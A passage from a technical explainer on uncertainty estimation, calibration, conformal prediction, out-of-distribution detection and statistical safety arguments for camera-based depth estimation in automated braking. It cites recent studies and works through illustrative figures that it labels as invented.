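If the error is 4 metres, the loss is 8.0 for a $\sigma$ of 1 metre, 1.9 for 4 metres and 2.8 for 16 metres, so the loss is lowest when $\sigma$ equals the actual error. But the network can learn only the typical error of similar-looking training pixels.

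**Learned confidence** is a similar method in which the network outputs a confidence $C$ and training minimises $Ce - \alpha \ln C$, where $e$ is the error and $\alpha$ is a constant. The minimum is at $C = \alpha/e$, so $\alpha/C$ can serve as an estimate of the error.

**Ensembles and dropout.** To build an ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and use the spread of their predicted depths as the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from one network by running it several times with random parts switched off. Liu and colleagues consider both methods impractical for large models. A sub-ensemble takes less computation because it repeats only the last part of the network. Test-time augmentation compares the depth maps predicted for an image and its flipped copies.

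A network can predict a distribution over depths by dividing the depth range into bins and giving each bin a probability. For the 34-pixel figure in the geometry section, it could assign half the probability to 35 metres (a child) and half to 50 metres (an adult). The mean, 42.5 metres, matches neither case, but the full distribution still includes the nearer depth, which a cautious braking function could act on.

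### Five methods on Depth Anything V2

In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth*, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) added five of these methods to Depth Anything V2. They fine-tuned the model separately on indoor scenes (NYU Depth v2), city streets (Cityscapes), aerial images (UseGeo) and household objects (HOPE). A pixel counted as wrong if it failed the δ1 test, and as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image. The table gives the share of wrong pixels that each method marked as uncertain, for the largest version of the model, and the computing time per indoor image.

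| Method | Indoor | Streets | Aerial | Objects | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 91% | 62% | 29% | 61% | 57 ms |
| Learned confidence | 27% | 49% | 48% | 43% | 57 ms |
| Sub-ensemble, 10 heads | 73% | 57% | 58% | 57% | 132 ms |
| Test-time augmentation | 60% | 43% | 60% | 58% | 173 ms |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 80% | 58% | 67% | 58% | 570 ms |

Predicted variance was the best method except on aerial images, and it added no measurable computing time. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the large distances in aerial images inflated the method's loss, which they had not adjusted. Dropout took ten times as long as the plain model. At 20 m/s, a car travels more than 11 metres in 570 milliseconds.

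The street results are weak. Marking half of the pixels at random would catch 50 per cent of the wrong ones, so 62 per cent is a modest gain. Even in the best street result, from predicted variance on the smallest version, only 69 per cent of the pixels marked as certain were accurate.

A median threshold also cannot work as an alarm, because it marks half the pixels as uncertain whether the depth map is perfect or every distance is wrong. Only the test on household objects involved a deliberate shift, from computer-generated training images to real test images, and at most half of the pixels marked as certain in that test were accurate.

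### Ranking errors is easier than stating their size

Suppose a braking function can tolerate an error of 5 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm when $\sigma$ exceeds 2.5 metres. Three pixels have a $\sigma$ of 1, 2 and 3 metres. On a dry road their errors are 1, 2 and 3 metres, and on a wet road they are 3, 6 and 9 metres. $\sigma$ ranks the pixels perfectly by error on both roads, but on the wet road the monitor misses the 6-metre error.

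Researchers mostly evaluate uncertainty estimates by how well they rank pixels, removing the most uncertain pixels first and checking how quickly the average error of the rest falls. Doubling or halving every $\sigma$ leaves this score unchanged. Kim and Huang (2026), in *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, therefore divided the actual error by the predicted uncertainty, a ratio that should be 1. On KITTI, none of the uncertainty estimates they tested was correctly scaled, and the ratios ranged from 0.6 to 6. For MonoProb, a self-supervised network, the ratio was 1.94 overall and more than 3 in the nearest depth range, where a braking function can tolerate the least error.

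Multiplying every $\sigma$ by one constant can correct the average. Kim and Huang measured this constant by comparing the network's depths with those from a stereo camera, and for 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates it was within 8 per cent of the constant fitted to lidar. But a constant that suits the middle distances still leaves the uncertainty too small for near objects. A constant also can't make MonoProb's $\sigma$ proportional to its actual error, which rises only 5.5-fold when $\sigma$ rises tenfold.

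They corrected it by retraining $\sigma$ to predict where the network disagrees with a second network of a different design. The ratio in the nearest range then became 0.96 on KITTI, the dataset on which both networks were trained.

### The calibration audit

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined seven models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from several images in one pass. These models output a learned confidence for each pixel, which other software uses to filter or weight the results. The audit converted this confidence, $C$, into an expected error, $\alpha/C$, and compared it with the actual error on 13 datasets.

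The confidence ranked errors reasonably well, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 within images. The stated errors were off by a median factor of 2.4 and were usually too small. For the five models trained on measured or rendered depth, 90 per cent intervals contained 29 to 71 per cent of the errors. Overconfidence generally grew with confidence. For MASt3R, one of the five, the actual error was about twice the stated error where the model was least confident and 15 times where it was most confident.

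Deng and colleagues then looked for the cause. They trained a new confidence output for one model, DUSt3R, until its predicted errors were accurate on the training images, but it was still overconfident on new scenes. Another model, St4RTrack, predicted errors of the right size on its training scenes but underestimated them sixfold on unseen scenes from the same datasets. Longer training would therefore not help, because the confidence output reflects errors under training conditions. A developer cannot assume that the predicted error will grow enough to warn of a distribution shift.

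A correction with two constants per model and dataset fixed coverage on average, but about two thirds of the held-out scenes were still more than five percentage points away from the intended coverage. A separate constant for each scene brought 87 per cent of them within five points, although fitting that constant required the scene's true depth.

The audit also included two monocular estimators, whose uncertainty estimates were wrong in opposite directions. Marigold's uncertainty, taken from the spread of ten runs, was far too small: its 90 per cent intervals contained the true depth for only 17 to 41 per cent of pixels. UniDepthV2 predicts its own error directly, and its predictions were 3 to 34 times the actual error. A monitor based on Marigold's uncertainty would miss many errors, while one based on UniDepthV2's would raise needless alarms. A developer who replaces one estimator with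 another therefore has to set the monitor's threshold again.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty of unknown quality into an interval with a guaranteed coverage. As *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains for another kind of depth measurement, the uncertainty may come from an ensemble, dropout or a predicted variance, and its absolute size does not matter. The common "split" version has four steps:

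1. Set aside $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training, each with a measured depth $d_i$.
2. For each example, compute the score $r_i = |d_i - \hat d_i| / \sigma_i$.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as $q$, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses.
4. For a new image, report the interval from $\hat d - q\sigma$ to $\hat d + q\sigma$.

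With 199 approaches to a stopped car and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, $k$ is 190. If the 190th smallest score is 2.3, an estimate of 40 metres with a $\sigma$ of 2 metres gives an interval from 35.4 to 44.6 metres.

The interval contains the true depth with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the sorted list, so it falls within the first 190 with a probability of 95 per cent. Given exchangeability, the guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

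For the braking function's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, developers need at least 999 calibration approaches. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$, so the list has no $k$-th score. With exactly 999, $q$ is the largest score. The guarantee applies only to average coverage over all conditions. If nine in ten approaches take place by day, coverage of 98 per cent by day and 68 per cent at night still averages 95 per cent.

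Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption. If developers calibrate on dry roads and errors are three times as large on wet ones, $q$ stays the same and the intervals for wet roads are too narrow. Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) write in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees "collapse" once a shift occurs, giving the example of a self-driving vehicle among pedestrians whose behaviour changes with traffic density and visibility. Some methods adjust the intervals without new measurements, but *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) points out that they assume "easy" shifts, for which unlabelled data reveal enough about the new conditions. Deng and colleagues tried four refinements that give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new one, but none brought more scenes close to the intended coverage.

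Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the intervals while the system runs. After each frame, their program measures the share $l_t$ of pixels whose true depth lay outside the interval and updates a width parameter:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \gamma\,(l_t - r)$$

Here $r$ is the permitted share of misses and $\gamma$ is a small step size. The intervals widen after too many misses and narrow after too few, so the long-run share of misses approaches $r$ under any shift. In a test on road images with $r$ set to 20 per cent, coverage was 80.00 per cent, as intended.

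However, the intervals averaged 18 metres in length, and the braking function has a margin of 5 metres. The 20 per cent of pixels that the intervals missed could also include the stopped car in every frame. Above all, the update needs the true depth after each frame. The method therefore suits a vehicle with a slow depth sensor, where the network fills the gaps between measurements, but a vehicle with only a camera cannot use it.

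### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar input checks whether an image resembles the training data, rather than estimating the depth error. Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation*, built one for existing depth networks. They kept the depth network's encoder, which turns an image into internal features, and trained a second network to reconstruct the image from those features. The second network learned only from familiar images, so it reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly, and a high average reconstruction error indicates that an image is unfamiliar.

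The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method failed to flag when used with MonoViT, trained on KITTI's images of German roads. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the KITTI test images.

| Alarm signal | Indoor scenes | Indian roads | Computer-generated roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Predicted variance | 97% | 98% | 99% |
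| Dropout | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Difference between two outputs | 35% | 100% | 96% |

The predicted variance was worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, because it was usually lower on them than on familiar ones. Yet the network's AbsRel rose from 0.08 on KITTI to 0.26 on the computer-generated roads, with no rise in predicted variance. Reconstruction was clearly the best signal here, but it is not reliable for every network. With Monodepth2 trained on indoor scenes, it missed 65 per cent of outdoor images.

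Hornauer and colleagues observed that the second network reproduced the outlines of unfamiliar images but not their colours. The detector may therefore respond mainly to colour, which MonoDepth hardly needed in van Dijk and de Croon's experiments. A change in the camera's pitch or mounting height can cause a large depth error but does not alter the colours, so this detector might miss it. The tests compared whole datasets and did not check whether the flagged images were the ones with large depth errors.

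### Confident errors of overall scale

An estimator that places everything 30 per cent too far away can still produce a depth map with sharp edges, a flat road and no flicker, so a monitor cannot detect the error from the map alone. The members of an ensemble may all make the same error, because they learned the typical sizes of objects from the same images. Kim and Huang found that two self-supervised networks agree with each other more than either agrees with lidar, and note that their method receives no signal where both networks make the same error.

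Training can also prevent the uncertainty from reflecting scale errors. Five of the seven audited models rescale their predictions before computing the training loss. A prediction that is 30 per cent too far everywhere therefore counts as having no error, and the confidence cannot be trained to reflect it. Kim and Huang likewise align the two sets of depths in each image before comparing them, which removes any difference in overall scale.

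Deng and colleagues compared MASt3R's stated errors with its actual errors on ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scenes, using only the model's most confident pixels. The actual errors were 1.1 to 2.1 times the stated ones with overall scale removed, and 2.5 to 5.9 times with scale errors included.

Per-pixel uncertainties also don't show whether the errors in different pixels are correlated. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels, each with an uncertainty of 10 per cent. If the errors are independent, the average distance to the car has an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent, but if they all come from a single error in scale, the uncertainty is still 10 per cent. In the second case, software that averages over the car and assumes independence would wrongly calculate an uncertainty of about 0.3 per cent.

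### Depth as a check on an object detector

A depth estimator can also act as a monitor. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses one to check an object detector that works from the same camera image. The software finds the outlines of nearby objects in the depth map and looks for matching objects in the detector's output. It then measures how well their boxes overlap and how much their distances differ. A set of rules converts these two measures into a collision risk between 0 and 1, and the vehicle slows down when the risk exceeds 0.5.

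In simulated valet parking, the vehicle avoided a collision in more than 80 per cent of cases, including one with a cow that the detector had never seen. Liao and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They also tested the method on recorded street scenes, some with artificial noise, rain or snow. These percentages follow from their counts:

| Condition | Share found by the depth check, of objects the detector found | Share found by the depth check, of objects the detector missed |
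|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 30% |
| Rare objects | 68% | 42% |
| Added noise | 58% | 47% |
| Added rain | 65% | 41% |
| Added snow | 36% | 35% |
| Night | 19% | 30% |

If the two methods failed independently, the two columns would be equal. In ordinary scenes, the depth check was much worse at finding the objects that the other method missed. Both methods missed the same 36 per cent of objects, compared with the 25 per cent expected from independent failures. At night, the failures no longer depended on each other, but the depth check found only 23 per cent of all objects.

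Failures that share an origin are called common-cause failures. If two channels fail independently, each in 1 of 100 cases, both fail in 1 of 10,000. If instead a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, both fail in about 1 of 1,000. Glare, a dirty windscreen or a wrong camera calibration affects every network that uses the image. Channels with separate cameras can also fail together, since a half-hidden pedestrian is difficult for any method.

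*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses depth for the opposite purpose, to suppress alarms. A segmentation model marks parts of the road that may be unknown objects, and the software discards those where the depth map is smooth. This removes false alarms caused by road markings or stains, but it would also remove a real obstacle that the depth network shows as flat road, as MonoDepth did with a fridge.

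### Checks from other sources of distance

Checking for a scale error requires a distance that does not depend on learned object sizes. The comparison below is based on how each of the four distance sources works, not on a test of all four on the same errors.

| Source | What it adds | Where it fails | Depends on the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Distance and closing speed of objects that reflect radio waves | Weak echoes from pedestrians; a stopped car can be hard to separate from roadside metal | No |
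| Laser (lidar) | Distance at many points | Few returns from wet asphalt and glass; fog and spray | No |
| Map | Distance to fixed objects such as signs | Contains no cars or people; needs an exact vehicle position | Usually, to find the sign in the image |
| Vehicle motion | Scale of the static scene, from wheel sensors and successive frames | At standstill, for moving objects and for points straight ahead | Yes |

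One reliable distance is enough to expose an error of overall scale. If radar puts a road sign at 30 metres and the estimator puts it at 39, the estimated distance to the car ahead is probably too long as well. But agreement on the sign does not rule out an error in structure. In the example of low sun on a wet road, the estimator misplaced only the stopped car, so the radar or laser would have had to measure the car itself to reveal the error.

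The threshold must allow for the second sensor's own error. If the radar distance may be 3 per cent too long, an estimate that overstates the true distance by 13 per cent may exceed the radar distance by only 9.7 per cent. The threshold then has to be about 9 per cent, which causes more false alarms.

### The monitor's own specification

A monitor needs stated limits of its own. The following entry is for the braking function at 20 m/s. Its permitted rates are placeholders.

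| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event to detect | Estimated distance more than 13% too long, at true distances from 38.6 to 43.6 m |
| Missed detections | At most 5% of the approaches on which the event occurs |
| False alarms | At most one in 10 hours of driving |
| Warning time | Before 38.6 m if radar takes over; before 48.6 m if the driver has to brake |
| Fallback | Radar distance; without radar, warn the driver and switch the function off |
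| Validity | Both rates measured separately by day, at night, in rain and in low sun |

**Missed detections.** Suppose the estimator exceeds its error limit on 1 of 50 approaches in low sun. If the monitor misses 5 per cent of these failures, the vehicle brakes too late on 1 of 1,000 approaches, assuming the fallback always works. Developers can measure this miss rate only on approaches where the estimator fails, so they need about 5,000 low-sun approaches to collect 100 failures. They can't use the rate at which a detector misses unfamiliar images instead, because the estimator may give the correct depth for an unfamiliar image.

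At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate in the tests by Hornauer and colleagues, a monitor that checks ten images per second would raise 18,000 false alarms in ten hours (360,000 images). Waiting for several alarms in a row prevents fewer false alarms than might be expected, because successive images are so similar, and the vehicle travels another 2 metres for each extra image. Drivers who receive frequent false warnings may also start to ignore them.

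**Warning time.** If radar takes over, the monitor has 0.25 seconds as the distance falls from 43.6 to 38.6 metres, enough for two or three images. A driver who reacts in one second needs the warning at 48.6 metres, before the event in the first row can occur. A monitor that hands over to the driver therefore has to detect the condition rather than the depth error. Examples of such conditions are low sun and a degraded camera image (which a monitor in Tesla's vehicles is meant to detect). Whether a threshold set in one condition keeps its rates in another is a separate question for the statistical argument.

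Slowing down, the fallback in *FuzzRisk*, suits a car park but can cause a rear-end collision on a motorway. Switching the function off is safe only if a driver is attentive, so a self-driving vehicle needs another fallback. The fallback must also work under the conditions that triggered the alarm. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen would not help, and a radar can take over only if it has detected the obstacle, such as a stopped car.

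## Statistical evidence and the argument for residual risk

Developers set a monitor's threshold or a limit on depth error using a finite number of recordings, but the vehicle will also drive in places and weather that they never recorded. To claim that the system meets a performance target, they have to show at a stated confidence that its failure rate is below the maximum allowed rate, using independent trials that were not used to tune it. They also have to list the assumptions that connect those trials to real driving.

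### From collisions to a testable limit

In ISO 21448, a validation target is the value developers use to argue that the acceptance criterion is met, such as a distance driven without needless braking. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) derives one from the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the system may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If a country's drivers cover $M$ kilometres a year and have $A$ rear-end collisions, the limit is one needless braking event per $M/A$ kilometres.

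Suppose this gives one per 2 million kilometres (an invented figure). If needless brakings occur independently and at a constant rate $R$, the probability of driving a distance $\tau$ without one is $e^{-R\tau}$. To reject a system at the limit with an error probability of at most $\delta$, developers need

$$\tau \ge \frac{-\ln \delta}{R}$$

A $\delta$ of 0.05 requires 6 million kilometres with no needless braking. Fifty test cars driving 400 kilometres a day would need 300 days to cover that distance.

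This limit is stricter than necessary, because most needless braking harms nobody. The standard therefore allows developers to divide it by the probability that needless braking causes harm. To take invented figures, if another vehicle follows closely in one case in five, and its driver fails to react in one in ten of those cases, only 1 needless braking in 50 causes a collision. The limit becomes one needless braking per 40,000 kilometres, and the test distance falls to 120,000 kilometres. The placeholder of one per 10,000 kilometres in the specification entry would be four times too lenient. Because the two probabilities cut the testing fiftyfold, they need as much evidence as the braking system. Betschinske and colleagues note that the calculation ignores the uncertainty in such probabilities.

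### Adding up failures over conditions

For late braking, the natural unit is an approach to a stationary car. Let $\pi_c$ be the share of approaches that take place in condition $c$, and $p_c$ the share of those on which the vehicle brakes too late. With $u$ for all the conditions that the developers have not identified, the total failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c + \pi_u\, p_u$$

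Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, credit *The missing link* with applying this kind of sum to perception errors. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Failure rate in the condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.01% | 0.00009 |
| Rain | 8% | 0.1% | 0.00008 |
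| Fog | 1% | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Unknown | 1% | ? | ? |

Fog contributes more than five times as much to the failure rate as clear weather does. Together, the known conditions account for 0.67 failures per 1,000 approaches, so a limit of 1 per 1,000 leaves 0.33 for unknown conditions. If unknown conditions make up 1 per cent of approaches, the vehicle can brake too late on at most 3.3 per cent of those approaches and still meet the limit.

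A tenfold improvement in clear weather would lower the total by only 0.00008, whereas switching the function off in fog would lower it by 0.000475, even if the monitor missed fog on 5 per cent of foggy approaches. The shares have to be based on approaches, not kilometres. If stopped cars are three times as common per kilometre in fog, fog accounts for about 3 per cent of approaches, and the risk in fog alone exceeds the limit.

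Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, calculate such a sum for a camera-based object detector, using 10,000 road images labelled by weather and time of day. For each situation they count the people that the detector found ($r$) and missed ($s$). They then express how thin the evidence is as an uncertainty $u$ between 0 and 1:

$$u = \frac{2}{r + s + 2}, \qquad \text{expected recall} = \frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}$$

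Recall is the share of people that the detector finds.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall recall does not show the result in fog. When Herd and colleagues weighted the situations by their frequency, the overall recall was again 0.653, because the weights came from the same images, but its uncertainty was 21 times as large as for the pooled count. A vehicle maker would have to take the weights from the traffic its vehicles will encounter.

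Condition labels can also be wrong. In a further test, Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog group, and the apparent recall in fog rose noticeably because there were few genuine fog results to outweigh them. They also count every person as a separate trial, but one image can contain several people, so the 22 people in fog may come from only a few scenes.

### How many trials a limit requires

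Suppose the true failure rate is exactly the limit $\alpha$. The probability that $n$ independent trials all succeed is then $(1-\alpha)^n$. Developers who want to pass such a system with a probability of at most $\delta$ need $(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta$, and therefore

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This is the zero-failure bound. At 95 per cent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $n$ is roughly $3/\alpha$:

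| Limit on the failure rate | Independent trials without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The specification entry's limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 approaches. At one stationary object per 100 kilometres, that is about 300,000 kilometres, the same distance the earlier formula gives for one collision per 100,000 kilometres. Counting approaches instead of kilometres therefore does not reduce the amount of ordinary driving required. It helps only if developers can collect approaches faster than they occur in traffic, for example on a test track.

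A system that meets the limit can still fail the test. With the failure rate of 0.00067 from the fog example, which is within the limit, a system has only about a 13 per cent chance of completing 2,995 approaches without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, its true failure rate must be at most about 1 in 28,000.

Developers also may not simply extend a failed test. A test that allows one failure requires about 4,740 approaches. If developers plan for 2,995, see one failure and then continue to 4,740, a system exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and the probability of wrongly passing it rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

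**Why frames do not count.** Successive frames of one drive show nearly the same scene, so their errors are correlated. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of frames per drive and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. A hundred drives of 300 frames each give 30,000 frames, apparently enough for a limit of 0.01 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 200 independent trials, too few even for a limit of 1 per cent. Separate recordings can also depend on each other. Patel and Jung point out that some scenes in the driving dataset nuScenes come from one continuous drive and share its weather and vehicle.

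### Testing a threshold in another condition

ISO 21448 includes the statistical argument by Vaicenavicius and colleagues as an example. According to Patel and Jung, that example assumes a single environment and does not address whether the argument holds in another. They developed a test for this and applied it to a detector that finds cars in laser scans.

Their detector combines four networks and gives each detection an uncertainty, based either on how much the networks disagree about the car's position and size or on how confident they are that it exists. The software accepts a detection if its uncertainty is at most a threshold $\tau$. For each frame $f$, let $a_f(\tau)$ be the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, or zero if there are none. The performance target limits the average of this share over the frames of a condition $c$:

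$$A_c(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[a_f(\tau) \mid f \in c\right] \le \alpha$$

The test has four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds and divide the recordings into one part for selection and another for testing.
2. In the first condition, say clear weather, try the candidates from the lowest upwards. Keep the last one that passes a statistical test of the target before any candidate fails. As with conformal prediction, the resulting guarantee holds only for data like those used in the selection.
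3. Apply this threshold unchanged to the test recordings from another condition, such as rain, and calculate a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ for $A_c$ there.
4. If $U$ is at most $\alpha$, the target is *applicable* in rain. If $L$ is above $\alpha$, it is *not applicable*. Otherwise the outcome is *not determined*.

If the lowest candidate fails in step 2, there is no threshold to transfer. Patel and Jung allowed an error probability of 5 per cent for the selection and 2.5 per cent for each of the two possible wrong decisions. At a limit of 1 per cent, the zero-failure bound requires at least 299 independent units in every condition for selection and 368 for testing. An argument that relies on several outcomes has to divide the error probability among them, which raises these numbers.

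The tests covered transfers between near and far, between clear weather and rain, and between the datasets KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. The target limits were 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, with 5 and 10 per cent added for exploration. Counted in sequences, the available 45 KITTI drives and 150 nuScenes scenes were too few for any of the target limits. Only 5 of the 240 transfers led to a decision, all of them "applicable" at the exploratory limit of 10 per cent. The 24 rain scenes were too few even for that limit.

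When the same data were counted in frames, 168 of the 240 transfers gave a decision, and many were "not applicable". At the 1 per cent limit, a threshold transferred from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five random splits of the data, and some transfers between near and far also failed. In rain, thresholds failed only at the exploratory limits. Patel and Jung regard the sequence as the proper unit, so these frame-level failures are indications rather than proof.

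They also examined what had changed when a threshold failed. The next table includes the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Transfer | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% | None reported |
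| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% | Errors spread differently over the frames |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% | Uncertainties lower on KITTI |

In the last two rows, the uncertainty separated correct from incorrect estimates at least as well as before, but the threshold no longer kept the errors within the limit, which a developer who checked only AUROC in rain would have missed.

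The transferred thresholds that met the 1 per cent limit accepted at most 29 per cent of correct detections. In some cases they accepted almost no detections, which satisfies the target because a frame without accepted detections counts as zero error. Patel and Jung therefore report the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts, and recommend a second target for missed objects.

The test can be applied to depth estimation, but the figures cannot, because rain affects a laser differently from a camera. The test requires only a value between 0 and 1 for each independent unit. For the braking function, this value could be 1 if the monitor accepts an approach on which the estimated distance is more than 13 per cent too long, and 0 otherwise. Developers would use data from dry roads to select a threshold for the estimator's uncertainty, then test it unchanged on wet roads. They would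 also have to report how often the function remains available, because a monitor that always switches it off would pass the test.

### Limits for each scenario

The tolerable error depends on what the vehicle is doing as well as on conditions such as rain. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied this in *When and How Severely* using Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path and a written explanation. They applied eight alterations involving noise, fog or brightness to 1,996 driving clips. For each scenario, they found the strongest noise at which the average path error stayed within 15 per cent of its normal value.

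They also measured how far the altered image moved the planned path. For the cases where the explanation changed, they sorted the shifts into six bands and called the top two, which averaged 76 and 124 metres, high-severity. The shares of changed explanations in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Scenario | Strongest tolerated noise (95% interval) | Explanation changed | High severity, of those changed |
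|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 50 (10 to 70) | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 (30 to 70) | 40% | 3.0% |
| Stop signal | 70 (50 to 70) | 25% | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 70 (50 to 70) | 36% | 8.8% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single noise limit is inadequate and that each scenario needs its own limit and severity rate. The severity figures support the second conclusion. At a stop signal, the model either stops or drives on, so a changed decision moves the path a long way. Failures at intersections appear to be rare, but explanations changed more often there than in lane keeping.

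The evidence for different noise limits is weaker because the intervals overlap and 70 was the strongest noise tested. On the clips with a scenario label, the overall limit stayed at 50 only because the average error at 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres above the permitted 2.209. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who call their study exploratory, tested one model with artificial image changes. They work for NVIDIA, which supplied the dataset.

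Pairing a limit with a severity still makes sense for depth. In the hazard analysis, the same overstatement of distance led to a much harder impact at 30 m/s than at 10 m/s, so two entries could allow late braking equally often but carry very different risks.

### Ways to reduce road testing

Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the test distance and concluded that none can fully replace road tests. Besides the methods already described, seven of them are relevant to a depth estimator. The last column applies their findings to depth estimation.

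| Approach | How it saves testing | Weak point for a depth estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 63% instead of 95% needs a third of the distance | A system exactly at the limit passes 37 times in 100 |
| Sequential testing | Developers may stop early or continue after a failure, by rules set in advance | The rules protect against a bad system only if they are at least as strict as the limit |
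| Redundant channels | Each channel may fail more often | Two networks with the same camera share errors |
| Extreme value analysis | Frequent near misses predict rare collisions | A car missing from the depth map may cause no near misses first |
| Replayed recordings | Old drives can test new software | A new camera or mounting position needs new drives |
| Demanding routes | More failures per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to convert the result to ordinary driving |
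| Chosen scenarios | Simulation or track tests replace distance | No accepted measure of sufficient coverage |

They say that 99 per cent confidence requires 4.6 times the distance needed for 67 per cent. Their formula gives a factor of about 4.2, and 4.6 is the factor between 63 and 99 per cent.

Bayesian statistics can also seem to reduce the required test distance, because that distance depends on the prior, a distribution that expresses what developers believe about the failure rate before the test. A test without failures must cover the $3.0/R$ derived above with a flat prior, but only $1.9/R$ with Jeffreys' prior, another common choice. The reduction comes entirely from a prior that favours low failure rates, not from additional evidence, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that using Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify a shorter test. Data from an earlier vehicle could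 justify a better prior, but there is no standard method for this, and even a small change to the system can make old results unrepresentative.

### The argument for one specification entry

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Priyadershi and Frtunikj set out theirs as a goal, a strategy, evidence and assumptions. The same form suits the entry for a stationary car at 18 to 20 m/s in daylight:

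| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the stated condition, the braking function acts too late on fewer than 1 in 1,000 approaches, with 95% confidence |
| Strategy | Show that the depth error stays within its limit, that the vehicle can stop if it does, and that the function notices when it leaves the condition |
| Evidence 1 | 2,995 approaches from separate drives, none with a distance more than 13% too long when braking was due |
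| Evidence 2 | Measurements of total delay and braking on a dry road |
| Evidence 3 | Miss rates of the monitor at low sun, in rain and with a tilted camera |
| Assumption 1 | The recorded approaches resemble those in operation |
| Assumption 2 | The approaches are independent |
| Assumption 3 | The reference lidar measures the distance to the stationary car correctly |
| Assumption 4 | The estimator, camera and windscreen are the ones tested |

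The argument is only as strong as its weakest row, and several of them can break without any visible change in the test results.

Suppose the recordings contain cars and vans but no low trailers. If trailers make up 1 per cent of stationary vehicles on the road and the estimator misplaces one in five of them, they add 0.002 to the failure rate, twice the permitted total, even though all 2,995 recorded approaches are faultless.

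The approaches are not independent if the developers film 60 parked cars 50 times each. They then have 3,000 approaches but perhaps only 60 independent trials, which support a limit of about 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

The argument is also weak where a vehicle leaves the specified condition and the monitor does not detect it. If 2 per cent of approaches take place in low sun, the monitor misses 5 per cent of these, and the estimator fails on one in five of those it misses, then undetected low sun causes a failure rate of 0.0002 per approach, a fifth of the permitted rate. The 2,995 approaches did not cover low sun, and the claim as worded excludes these failures, so the vehicle maker has to count them elsewhere.

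A software update invalidates the first piece of evidence. If the camera is unchanged, developers can run the new estimator on the old recordings. But if they tune each version until it passes on the same 2,995 approaches, those recordings gradually become training data, and the bound no longer holds. They need to set aside some approaches that no developer uses for tuning.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

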